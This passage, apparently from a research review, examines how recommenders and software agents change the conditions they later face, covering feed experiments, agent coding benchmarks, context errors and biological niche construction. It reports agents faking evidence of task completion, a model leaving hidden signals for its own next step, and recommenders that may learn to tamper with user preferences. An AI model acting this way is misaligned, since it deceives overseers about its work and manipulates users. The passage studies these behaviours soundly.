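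In one experiment, the extension moved divisive posts down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. Afterwards they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. In the other, the extension added divisive posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and people felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals at least three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the trial.

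Experiments with video recommendations have found smaller effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for an average of 23 minutes. After each video, a "slanted" recommender offered three videos on the same side of the issue and one on the opposite side, while a "balanced" recommender offered two from each side.

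Slanted recommendations made liberals choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives choose them 12 points less often. Their effect on policy opinions was mostly indistinguishable from zero, although the studies could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

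The videos themselves could be persuasive. Among moderates, starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video sometimes changed opinions by two or three times the smallest recommender effect the study could reliably detect. The recommender may have had a weak effect because changing the mix from two in four to three in four was too small an intervention to matter in one session.

The fourth experiment assigned people to watch videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, to test the idea that recommenders lead people down a "rabbit hole". Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found no substantial effect on political attitudes, but they couldn't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people. They also found that YouTube's actual recommendations on these topics did not become steadily more extreme.

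*A seven-week trial of X's own algorithm*

The most informative trial of whether a feed's effects persist is in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

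Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions.

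Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and users who switched to it became more likely to follow those activists. Users who switched away from it kept following the accounts they already followed. If all users had seen the chronological feed at the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never used it during the trial.

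Restoring the old ranking rule would therefore not bring back the old feed. The list of followed accounts is part of the recommender's environment, and it still reflects past recommendations even if a user's underlying tastes have not changed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why an earlier study found no political effects from replacing Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms with chronological feeds.

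The two groups in the X trial may also have reacted differently because they contained different kinds of people. Users had chosen their original feeds themselves, and those who had picked the chronological one were somewhat older and more likely to have a college education. The difference in results remained after adjusting for such characteristics, but the adjustment can't rule out differences in personality.

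Neither switch affected people's party identification or their hostility towards the other party. In a summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identity may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in hostility, but their extension targeted divisive posts, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compared X's feeds without altering them.

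### How the trials compare with the simulations

Real people seem to change much more slowly than simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarised its simulated users within 30 articles. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, the change of about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale came after a week. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so a typical participant might have seen around a thousand posts in that time.

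The comparison is rough because the simulations and the trials measure different things. A preference in the simulations is a tendency to click on a certain kind of item, whereas the trials mostly measured people's stated opinions of parties and policies. Someone could develop a taste for angry political videos without changing their mind about the minimum wage.

Liu and colleagues' data on viewing choices come closer to what the simulations describe. If people had picked videos at random, the slanted recommender would have changed their choices by about 12 percentage points just by offering more videos from one side. The observed changes of 6 and 12 points were no larger, so there is no sign that a one-sided selection made people want more of the same within a session.

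The simulations also assume that a recommender gains from changing its users. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, changing the number of divisive posts had no statistically significant effect on how long people used X or how often they shared or liked posts. Divisive posts got no more engagement than other political posts.

A small effect is still possible. People whose feeds contained extra divisive posts liked 5.5% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.5% in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance in a trial with 529 people. If the difference were real, a platform with millions of users could detect it and train on it.

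These trials tested what happens when researchers change a feed or people change their settings, but none retrained a recommender on the people it had influenced. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, showing that a platform's recommender engages in user tampering would require knowing what policy it would have learned if its users' preferences could not change. Outside researchers can't train that comparison model, so evidence that an algorithm promotes divisive posts doesn't show that it learned to do so in order to change people.

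Short trials also can't show how large an effect will eventually become. Attitudes may adjust gradually, as in Brown, Hod and Kalemaj's model of environments with memory. If they cover a tenth of the remaining distance each week, a change of 2.1 degrees after one week implies an eventual change of 21 degrees. If they adjust fully in the first week, the eventual change is only 2.1 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues' result is consistent with both. A survey taken the day after the trial also can't show whether the effect fades once the feed returns to normal.

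A trial that assigns individual users to different feeds also can't detect changes that affect everyone on the platform. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them. People in the control group then see those posts too, so comparing the groups doesn't capture that part of the algorithm's influence. Measuring it would require comparing whole communities or platforms for long enough that the people who write the posts can adapt.

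## Agents that change their own workspace and record

A software agent leaves behind files, code, notes and a transcript as it works. If it continues the same project later, these become its inputs. An agent that saves dates in the wrong format on Monday has to work with them on Tuesday. Researchers can copy, restore and edit a workspace exactly, which they can't do with the tastes of a recommender's users, so they can run better-controlled experiments on agents than on recommenders.

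*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents that reset after each task with agents whose behaviour depends on what they have stored. A developer can check an agent that resets by looking at one task at a time, but an agent that relies on stored information can mishandle a harmless request because of something it saved weeks earlier.

### Code that gets worse with each request

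*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents keep extending their own code. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new request and the code it has written so far, but no transcript of its earlier sessions. The requests describe what the program should do and leave its internal design to the agent. The agent never sees the tests.

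In one problem, an agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent builds Python into every part of the first version, it will have a lot to rewrite later.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Each checkpoint's tests include all those from earlier checkpoints, so one mistake can count against an agent several times. Without the older tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. Opus 4.6 passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the request explicitly states, at 67.3% of checkpoints. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the newest models tested, and stronger ones have come out since.

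Orlanski and colleagues also measured two aspects of code quality. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in highly complex functions. Each function f has a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where SLOC(f) is its number of lines and CC(f) is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Each if-statement adds a path. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

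Suppose a program has one large function with 100 lines and a CC of 20, and ten small functions with 25 lines and a CC of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent then adds a new feature to the large function, and it grows to 144 lines and a CC of 30, erosion rises to 0.64.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

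Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one of Opus 4.7's projects, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had written a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven settings instead of one shared helper function.

The quality of code that people write also tends to decline, but less. The researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects at points throughout their histories. In the latest versions, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 in the agents' code. Among the human projects with enough history to compare, erosion rose in 53% and verbosity in 68%. For verbosity, the agents therefore differed from people more in how fast it rose than in how often. Agents' verbosity grew by 0.0144 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.0022 between sampled versions of the human projects. This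 comparison is rough, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while any amount of work can separate two sampled versions.

Asking for better code helped at first. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But across the prompts tested, quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with the prompt that listed bad habits. That prompt also lowered the share of checkpoints at which GPT 5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

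It is less clear that the decline in quality causes later failures. The core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. But erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The length of the program predicted both better. The later requests may also have been harder. To measure how much the agents' own code contributed, researchers would have to give an agent the same later request with a clean codebase.

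### The same task with and without the agent's own code

Many benchmarks prevent this kind of self-caused shift by design. *EvoArena* (2026), for instance, applies a reference update after each task in one of its task sets, so an agent's mistakes don't carry over to the next task.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, compared agents under two conditions on 98 development tasks, or milestones, from the histories of seven open-source projects. In the continuous condition, an agent worked through a project's milestones and kept building on its own code. In the independent condition, it started each milestone with a clean copy of the code from the project's real history.

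Agents scored above 80% in the independent condition. In the continuous condition, where they built on their own earlier work, the best score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

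precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. Suppose a milestone requires 20 new tests to pass, and the agent fixes 19 of them but breaks 80 old ones. Recall is 95%, precision is 20% and the score is 33%. Milestones have an average of 6,218 old tests, so those 80 would be about 1.3%. A low score therefore doesn't mean most of the program has stopped working. The formula was the same in both conditions, though, so it can't explain the gap on its own.

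As a project went on, the agents kept adding features at a nearly steady pace, but their cumulative precision levelled off. In Opus 4.6's runs, failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the problems. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write code but could not stop old faults from accumulating.

This is good evidence of harmful self-caused shift, but two other differences between the conditions could account for part of the gap. In the continuous condition, the agent also carried a long history of its own work, which can cause errors by itself. And the researchers derived the task descriptions from the developers' solutions, so the descriptions may suit the developers' code better than agent code that works equally well but is designed differently.

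*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a design that could help with the second problem. It gives agents the same later request on human code, verified agent code and unverified agent code. If agents did as well on verified agent code as on human code, their difficulty with agent code would come from its errors rather than its unfamiliar style.

A similar decline appears in web development. *EvoWeb* (2026) gave agents 320 requests across 32 web applications, and runtime errors became more frequent as the requests accumulated. Agents did worst when a request required them to combine features from several earlier ones.

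### Errors in the conversation history

A language model usually reads the conversation so far before each response, so its earlier answers are part of its input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in that history lead to more mistakes.

Each model had a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. If a model got each turn right 99% of the time and never corrected itself, its chance of a perfect run would stay above one half until turn 69. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below one half within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

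To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A fall in accuracy therefore meant the model was making new mistakes, not just carrying forward old ones.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it resembles the compounding error in imitation learning. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history, which shows that length alone does some harm. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

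#### What reduces the effect

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have led these models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation of the text. The history also omits their earlier reasoning, so they may approach each turn more independently. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

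Models also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns of the history, which left fewer old mistakes for the models to read. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total and the next word. But an agent that drops old turns from a software project may lose a decision it still needs.

Asking Gemma 3 models to check their earlier answers helped at first, but the checks used up the context window, and accuracy later fell more sharply. The same request barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which often made mistakes in the checks.

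Reasoning may not fully solve the problem on other tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Even when they correctly judged that the draft was wrong, most models did worse than they did without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level, while models in the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft.

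#### A counter with a planted error

Serval (October 2026) followed up in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a 400-step record-keeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed one record and wrote down how many it had processed so far. It never got the count wrong across 20 runs and 8,000 steps.

Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and did not correct it. In a second set of runs, a program supplied the true count before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

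This fits the definition of a mismatch because nothing in the model had broken. Adding one to the last number works as long as that number is right. The fix that worked changed the environment, but it required a reliable source outside the model's own record.

Adding information can also make an agent perform worse. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the model lost count in all 20 runs. The same happened when the inserted text was a list of the codes the model had already seen, though that list was useful for another part of the task. Developers who add notes to keep an agent on task therefore need to test those notes.

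#### Errors and recovery in longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that repeating or building on earlier mistakes contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text-based household simulation. They made these estimates by reading descriptions of the runs, and they note that such judgements are subjective.

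Agents can recover from early mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful runs were also much more likely than failed ones to respond to an error message while recovery was still possible (92% against 37%).

### A clean record of a damaged workspace

If mistakes in an agent's history cause more mistakes, deleting them from the history could help, but it would not undo them in the workspace. Many agent systems already shorten or repair the history when it gets long.

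Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the workspace and the record separately. Agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. At 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong entry, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same workspace with different versions of the record. They measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect squares ended up right.

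With the original record, the models got 50% of these squares right. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct entry raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an unhelpful note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct entry, but the wrong entry was still in the grid. Accuracy fell to 44%.

Both edits showed the models the right answer, but the false record also implied that the square needed no more work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did worse on squares that the edit didn't mention. The two edits also seemed to come from different speakers, the note from the user and the false entry from the agent.

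A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, the researchers chose whether to keep the change and whether the record showed success or failure. The table shows the share of tasks that the two models then completed.

| | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record reports success | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Record reports failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

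The models did better when the record was true, whether it showed success or failure. A false record of failure could lead an agent to repeat an action it had already completed. In tasks where the agent had added a new database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs when the record wrongly showed that the first attempt had failed, and in 4% when it correctly showed success.

Records can also be false without anyone editing them. Agents declared the grid task finished in 1,074 of the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their starting points. In 393 of those, the grid contained a wrong entry that the record listed as successfully saved. In AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 changes that the record listed as successful were in the database. How often a record is wrong therefore depends heavily on the task and on what the tools confirm.

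### Changes made by others

An accurate record can also become false when the world changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls an observation stale when it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what the agent would see if it looked again. In the paper's example, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly answers that shipping is not free.

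One study tested three models on 40 questions about files that changed just after the model had read them. With the old text still in context, the models answered between 15 and 24 questions correctly. An alert that a file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. When a program updated the old text or made the model read the file again, all three models answered all 40 correctly. The models had only a few simple tools and the files were local, so this approach may be harder to apply to a website or database that other people control.

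Memory that lasts for months has the same problem. Ding and colleagues note that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher, and that an agent can repeat a previously successful procedure where it no longer fits. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers paid more attention to storing and finding memories than to correcting or removing them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a broader set of external changes in *SWE-Shift*. They saved an agent's state partway through a coding task and ran the agent twice from that point, once with no change and once after a change such as a colleague's edit, a revised goal or a new way of calling a tool. The benchmark has 120 scenarios and introduces each change at nine points.

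All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.3% of the unchanged continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones. When it succeeded without the change, it also succeeded with the change only 30% of the time. Kimi K2.6's rate was 35%, but it had far fewer successes without the change. No system succeeded in both versions of any task in which a tool or session changed or evidence became outdated.

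Some of these failures would not show up in ordinary tests. In one case, a colleague added a feature to the web framework Django, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed that feature while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests still passed.

The drop is this large partly because marking was stricter after a change. An agent also had to show that it had looked at the current state, and in some scenarios it failed for not doing so even though its code passed the original tests. Huang and colleagues also tried telling five of the systems about the change, letting them check the current state and removing the earlier conversation. Together these steps raised success in both versions by 6 to 9 percentage points, but to no more than 17.5%.

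SWE-Shift and SWE-Milestone use different tasks and scores, so their results can't show whether agents cope worse with their own changes or with other people's. An agent's own changes should be easier to notice because they are normally in its record, whereas it has to discover what a colleague did. But an agent that believes its earlier work was correct has less reason to check it.

### Drift and intent

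These experiments show that agents can make their own later conditions worse, but not that they do so in order to influence what they will face later. Serval says that the counter experiment does not measure intent or goals, and continuing a pattern is enough to explain the model's behaviour there. In that experiment and in Sinha and colleagues' main test, the researchers planted the errors themselves.

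Agents sometimes write false records without any help. *Failure as a Process* found that in 26% of failed runs, the agent used fake evidence to claim a result or completion. A later session could rely on such a claim, but the agent may only have been trying to end the current task. To test whether later benefits also motivate false records, researchers would have to vary whether these records help the agent later and see whether it writes them more often when they do.

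Messy code is also an unlikely strategy for gaining an advantage, since it tends to make the agent's own later work harder. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the agent has an incentive to keep the codebase in good order, which would raise its performance over a whole project. Training on separate tasks hides that incentive, because each task ends before the benefits arrive. Deng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. GPT 5.2-Codex, a version of GPT 5.2 specialised for coding, scored 13.5% in the continuous condition, compared with 23.3% for the general version.

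Developers could reveal the incentive by training agents on whole projects and rewarding the final result. Agents might then learn to write code that is easier to extend. But the same training would reward any other change to the workspace that raised the final score, including hidden signals like those the model in the MONA loan experiment learned to leave for its own next step.

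## Niche construction and what it does to mismatch remedies

A coding agent that works among files it wrote earlier is in much the same position as many living things. Spiders live on webs they spun, and earthworms live in soil that earlier worms dug. In the 1980s the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that evolutionary theory mostly left out the effects organisms have on their environments. He wrote the argument as two pairs of equations, which appear in *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 2003).

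### Lewontin's equations

Let O be the state of a population of organisms and E the state of its environment. According to Lewontin, the classical picture of evolution amounts to

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E).

Here the organisms respond to the environment, but the environment changes only for reasons of its own, such as a shift in climate. Lewontin thought that another pair of equations came closer to the truth:

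dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E).

The environment's history now depends on the organisms as well.

The functions f and g could take almost any form. In a simple case, O is the temperature that suits a population of animals best and E is the temperature they live in, so their mismatch is E − O. If the climate warms by 0.1 degrees a century and natural selection removes a tenth of the mismatch each century, the mismatch grows until it reaches 1 degree, where selection moves O as fast as the climate moves E.

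Suppose the animals also dig burrows and deepen them over time, which removes another four tenths of the mismatch each century. Selection and digging together then remove half of the mismatch each century, and the mismatch settles at 0.2 degrees. If the animals instead stripped the shade from their habitat, warming it by an extra 0.2 degrees a century, the mismatch would settle at 3 degrees. Organisms can therefore make a mismatch smaller or larger by changing their environment.

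In these equations the environment's state also depends on its earlier state, because g gives a rate of change. The equations are therefore closer to the versions of performative prediction where the environment has memory than to the basic distribution map, which depends only on the model in use.

### Altering a place, leaving it and passing it on

The biologist John Odling-Smee named this process niche construction in 1988. He and his colleagues define it as organisms modifying their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. They use "niche" to mean all the selection pressures a population faces.

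The definition includes choices because an animal can change the selection it faces by moving somewhere else. Auto-induced shift is just as broad, since it includes the robot that left its warehouse and drove into the rain. *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (Laland and Brown, 2006) also separates inceptive construction, which starts a change in selection, from counteractive construction, which neutralises an earlier one. The table gives an example of each combination.

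| | Altering a place | Moving to another |
|---|---|---|
| Inceptive | Beavers dam a stream and create a lake | People settle in a region with a new climate |
| Counteractive | A wasp cools its nest with drops of water | People leave a region that is becoming too dry |

Every organism affects its surroundings, so biologists need a test for which effects count as niche construction. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) describes a test with two criteria. The organism's activity must significantly change the environment, and that change must alter selection on that organism or another. To show that niche construction has caused evolution, a researcher must also find a population that has evolved in response. For many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown such a response.

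An effect also has to persist to influence evolution. A spider's web may not last the day, but spiders inherit genes for web-building and keep making new ones. Because there is nearly always a web, selection can act on how spiders live on it. Some African spiders, for example, build dummy spiders in their webs, probably to divert the birds that hunt them.

Other effects outlast the organisms that caused them. Odling-Smee and colleagues use the term ecological inheritance for the changed selection pressures that organisms leave to later generations through the environment. This is more like inheriting a house than inheriting genes, because the environment only has to last and doesn't need to be copied. It can also pass between unrelated organisms, at any point in their lives, and even from offspring to parents.

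A beaver dam changes the flow of nutrients and the mix of plants and animals nearby. It can therefore alter selection on traits that have little to do with building, such as a beaver's teeth or its resistance to disease. Families maintain dams over generations, so a young beaver may grow up beside a lake created by beavers that have since died.

Earthworms show how effective counteractive construction can be. Their ancestors lived in water. On land, earthworms tunnel, secrete mucus and drag leaves underground, making soil from which they can easily draw water. In temperate grassland they can consume up to 90 tons of soil per hectare each year, and each worm lives in soil made by many generations. They have kept the kidneys of a freshwater animal and still produce large amounts of urine.

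#### Farming and human genes

Niche construction can also change selection when no gene causes the construction. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after infancy. Some people keep producing lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, and the gene variants responsible are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming.

Laland and Brown cite a comparison across populations by Holden and Mace, which found that people took up dairying before the spread of the genetic variants that let adults digest lactose. Biologists had long thought that the variants spread first and made dairying worthwhile. The ability to digest lactose as an adult evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, through different genetic changes. Lloyd and colleagues describe adults who can't digest lactose in a world full of milk products as a case of mismatch. People created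 this mismatch by keeping cattle, though Lloyd and colleagues add that dairying was a net benefit from the start.

A self-made mismatch can also come from an unwanted side effect. One population of yam farmers in West Africa cut clearings in the forest, where mosquitoes bred in standing water and malaria became more common. Selection then favoured the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene, because a single copy protects against malaria. Neighbouring groups that speak related languages but farm differently do not show the same increase in the variant. This genetic remedy was imperfect, since people with two copies develop sickle-cell disease.

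### What the population-genetic models find

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman modelled this feedback mathematically in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, using a population with two genes. One gene influences how much an organism changes some resource in the environment. The amount of that resource then determines which variant of the other gene does better. In the simplest version, the resource depends only on what the population does, as *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* explains.

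That leaves out external change, so Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, also let the resource renew and run down independently of niche construction. Niche construction could still spread an otherwise harmful gene variant through the whole population. It could also preserve or remove genetic variety where selection would normally do the opposite. Even a small amount of construction, or construction with only a weak effect on the resource, could significantly change the outcome.

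Ecological inheritance also produces time lags. Suppose the resource depends on the average share of builders over the last ten generations, and selection favours a new variant of the second gene only when that average is above one half. If every animal starts to build, selection does not favour the new variant for the first five generations. If every animal stops after a long period of building, selection continues to favour it for four more generations.

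Odling-Smee and colleagues use "inertia" for a population's delayed response to selection and "momentum" for evolution that continues in the same direction after selection has stopped or reversed. Populations can also respond in the opposite direction to the one expected, or change suddenly after a long period of little change. A biologist who removed the cause of a harmful change might therefore see no improvement for generations, even if the remedy would eventually work.

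The spread of harmful variants is harder to explain. Suppose that building a nest lowers a bird's fitness on balance, but that a second trait, such as defending nests, is useful wherever there are nests. Builders' offspring tend to grow up near nests, so the two traits often occur in the same birds. As selection spreads the useful trait, the harmful one spreads with it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Hitchhiking depends on the builders and their descendants staying close to what they have built.

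These models show what can happen under their assumptions but give little evidence of how common it is. They have some experimental support. Laland, Matthews and Feldman cite work in which niche construction evolved rapidly in microbes, and an experiment in which adult fish altered their ecosystem in ways that changed which young fish did best in a later generation.

### Whether it is a separate evolutionary process

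Odling-Smee and colleagues claim that niche construction is a process in its own right, second only to natural selection in importance. Manning and Godfray's review of their book, *Niche Markets* (2004), describes it as a work of advocacy and calls the claims bold. Richard Dawkins wrote in 2004 that niche construction was "a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith".

That remark comes from *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which Kevin Laland, a leading advocate of the theory, wrote with four sceptics. They agree that organisms change their environments and that these changes can alter selection, but disagree about what follows for evolutionary theory.

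The sceptics define an evolutionary process as one that changes how common genes are, and they count four: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. Dairying made lactase more useful in adults, just as a colder climate might make thick fur more useful. Natural selection then changed how common the genes were. On this view, dairying was a cause of natural selection, and calling it a separate process confuses a process with its cause.

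Laland replies that a climate does not respond to the population it affects. Niche construction ties the environment to the organisms, often over many generations, and its direction comes from the information they carry in their genes or have learned. He would count anything that systematically biases selection as an evolutionary process.

Critics also deny that biologists had neglected the subject. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* quotes a review by Brodie, who called it a straw man to suggest that biologists think living things cannot influence selection. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* points to sexual selection, in which the preferences of one sex determine which members of the other reproduce, and to predators and their prey. Laland accepts that biologists had studied many such cases, but says they did so piecemeal and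 paid too little attention to indirect effects through physical resources and to the legacy those effects leave.

The sceptics ask for a successful prediction that standard theory could not explain, and Laland does not offer one. He points instead to a record of useful questions, such as how a dam affects distant descendants. That is a reasonable case for studying niche construction but a weaker one for rewriting evolutionary theory. Both sides accept the feedback Lewontin described, so the dispute does not affect it.

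Sceptics and proponents disagree about whether niche construction usually improves the fit between organisms and their surroundings, and this part of their dispute bears on mismatch. The sceptics see no reason why it should, because the definition covers every effect an organism has, including harmful ones. For example, parasites that compete for a host's resources can kill it sooner and destroy the place they live in. Laland expects construction to help the constructor on average in the short term, because selection or learning would eliminate behaviour that did not. He concedes that effects can build up, so that something helpful now does harm many generations later. Both sides think measurement could in principle settle the question.

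### How mismatched people are

Laland and Brown apply this reasoning to human beings. Many evolutionary psychologists hold that modern people are unusually badly matched to their surroundings, because human minds evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers and now have to cope with cities and computers. Laland and Brown think this view underestimates how far people have built those surroundings to suit themselves.

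A refrigerator stores food, as a squirrel's cache of acorns does, and air conditioning, like clothes and fires before it, keeps people at a comfortable temperature. A modern house looks nothing like the African savanna, but someone inside it may experience similar temperatures. Mismatch is therefore better measured by how much an environment differs in the respects that matter to the organism than by how novel it is.

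Niche construction can also repair damage from earlier construction. When people first crowded into towns, they exposed themselves to measles, smallpox and typhoid. Sewers, clean water and vaccines later removed much of the danger. Where culture doesn't solve the problem, genes may change instead, and faster than biologists once thought. Laland and Brown cite a review of more than 2,500 estimates of the strength of selection, from 62 species. Selection of the median strength would move a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans.

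Their main evidence that people remain well adapted is population growth. Human numbers rose sharply after the invention of farming, when conditions began to differ most from those of the past. If modern behaviour were mostly maladaptive, they argue, the population should be shrinking.

This is good evidence about reproduction but weaker evidence about health or happiness. Lloyd and colleagues count harm to well-being as mismatch even if it leaves the number of offspring unchanged, as a disease of old age may do. Population growth also reflects the combined effect of many causes, so large benefits from food and medicine could hide serious harm from something else. Laland and Brown themselves treat the taste for sugar, salt and fat as an exception, and they note that growing populations are a basic cause of overused resources and damaged habitats. Remedies can also arrive too late for some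 people, such as those who died of typhoid before sewers were built.

When a population successfully counteracts a mismatch, it also becomes more dependent on the remedy. Laland and Brown give the example of short sight. Reading and other close work have exposed genetic tendencies to short-sightedness that did little harm in earlier environments. Glasses then removed most of the disadvantage, so selection against those genes weakened, which causes no trouble as long as people have glasses.

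The burrowing animals show how large this dependence can become. After 10,000 years, the climate outside has warmed by 10 degrees, but the animals have adapted to only about 2 degrees of that because their burrows kept them cool. If the burrows collapsed, the animals would face a mismatch of about 8 degrees, compared with 1 degree for a population that had never dug burrows, provided it had survived.

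### Whether mismatch remedies ignore niche construction

Lloyd and colleagues say that a mismatch can end when organisms evolve, when they modify their environment through niche construction, or when both happen. They also warn that niche construction takes time, so people can be mismatched to a culture that has changed too quickly. It would therefore be largely wrong to object that they ignore niche construction and treat an environment as fixed once people have repaired it, for example by removing predators from an island.

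They recommend outside intervention mainly where the organism is unlikely to solve the problem in time. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by heading towards the light it reflects, and the lights of beach houses lead them inland to their deaths. Selection against this is very strong, but the turtles could die out before they evolve a better response. People can shield the lights or carry the hatchlings to the water.

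For human behaviour, Lloyd and colleagues summarise four strategies from a book by Terry Burnham and Jay Phelan:

- Add a better option, such as an artificial sweetener in place of sugar.
- Remove a bad option, for instance by keeping certain foods out of the house.
- Change the person's preferences, as a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant does.
- Rely on willpower, which many people have already tried without success.

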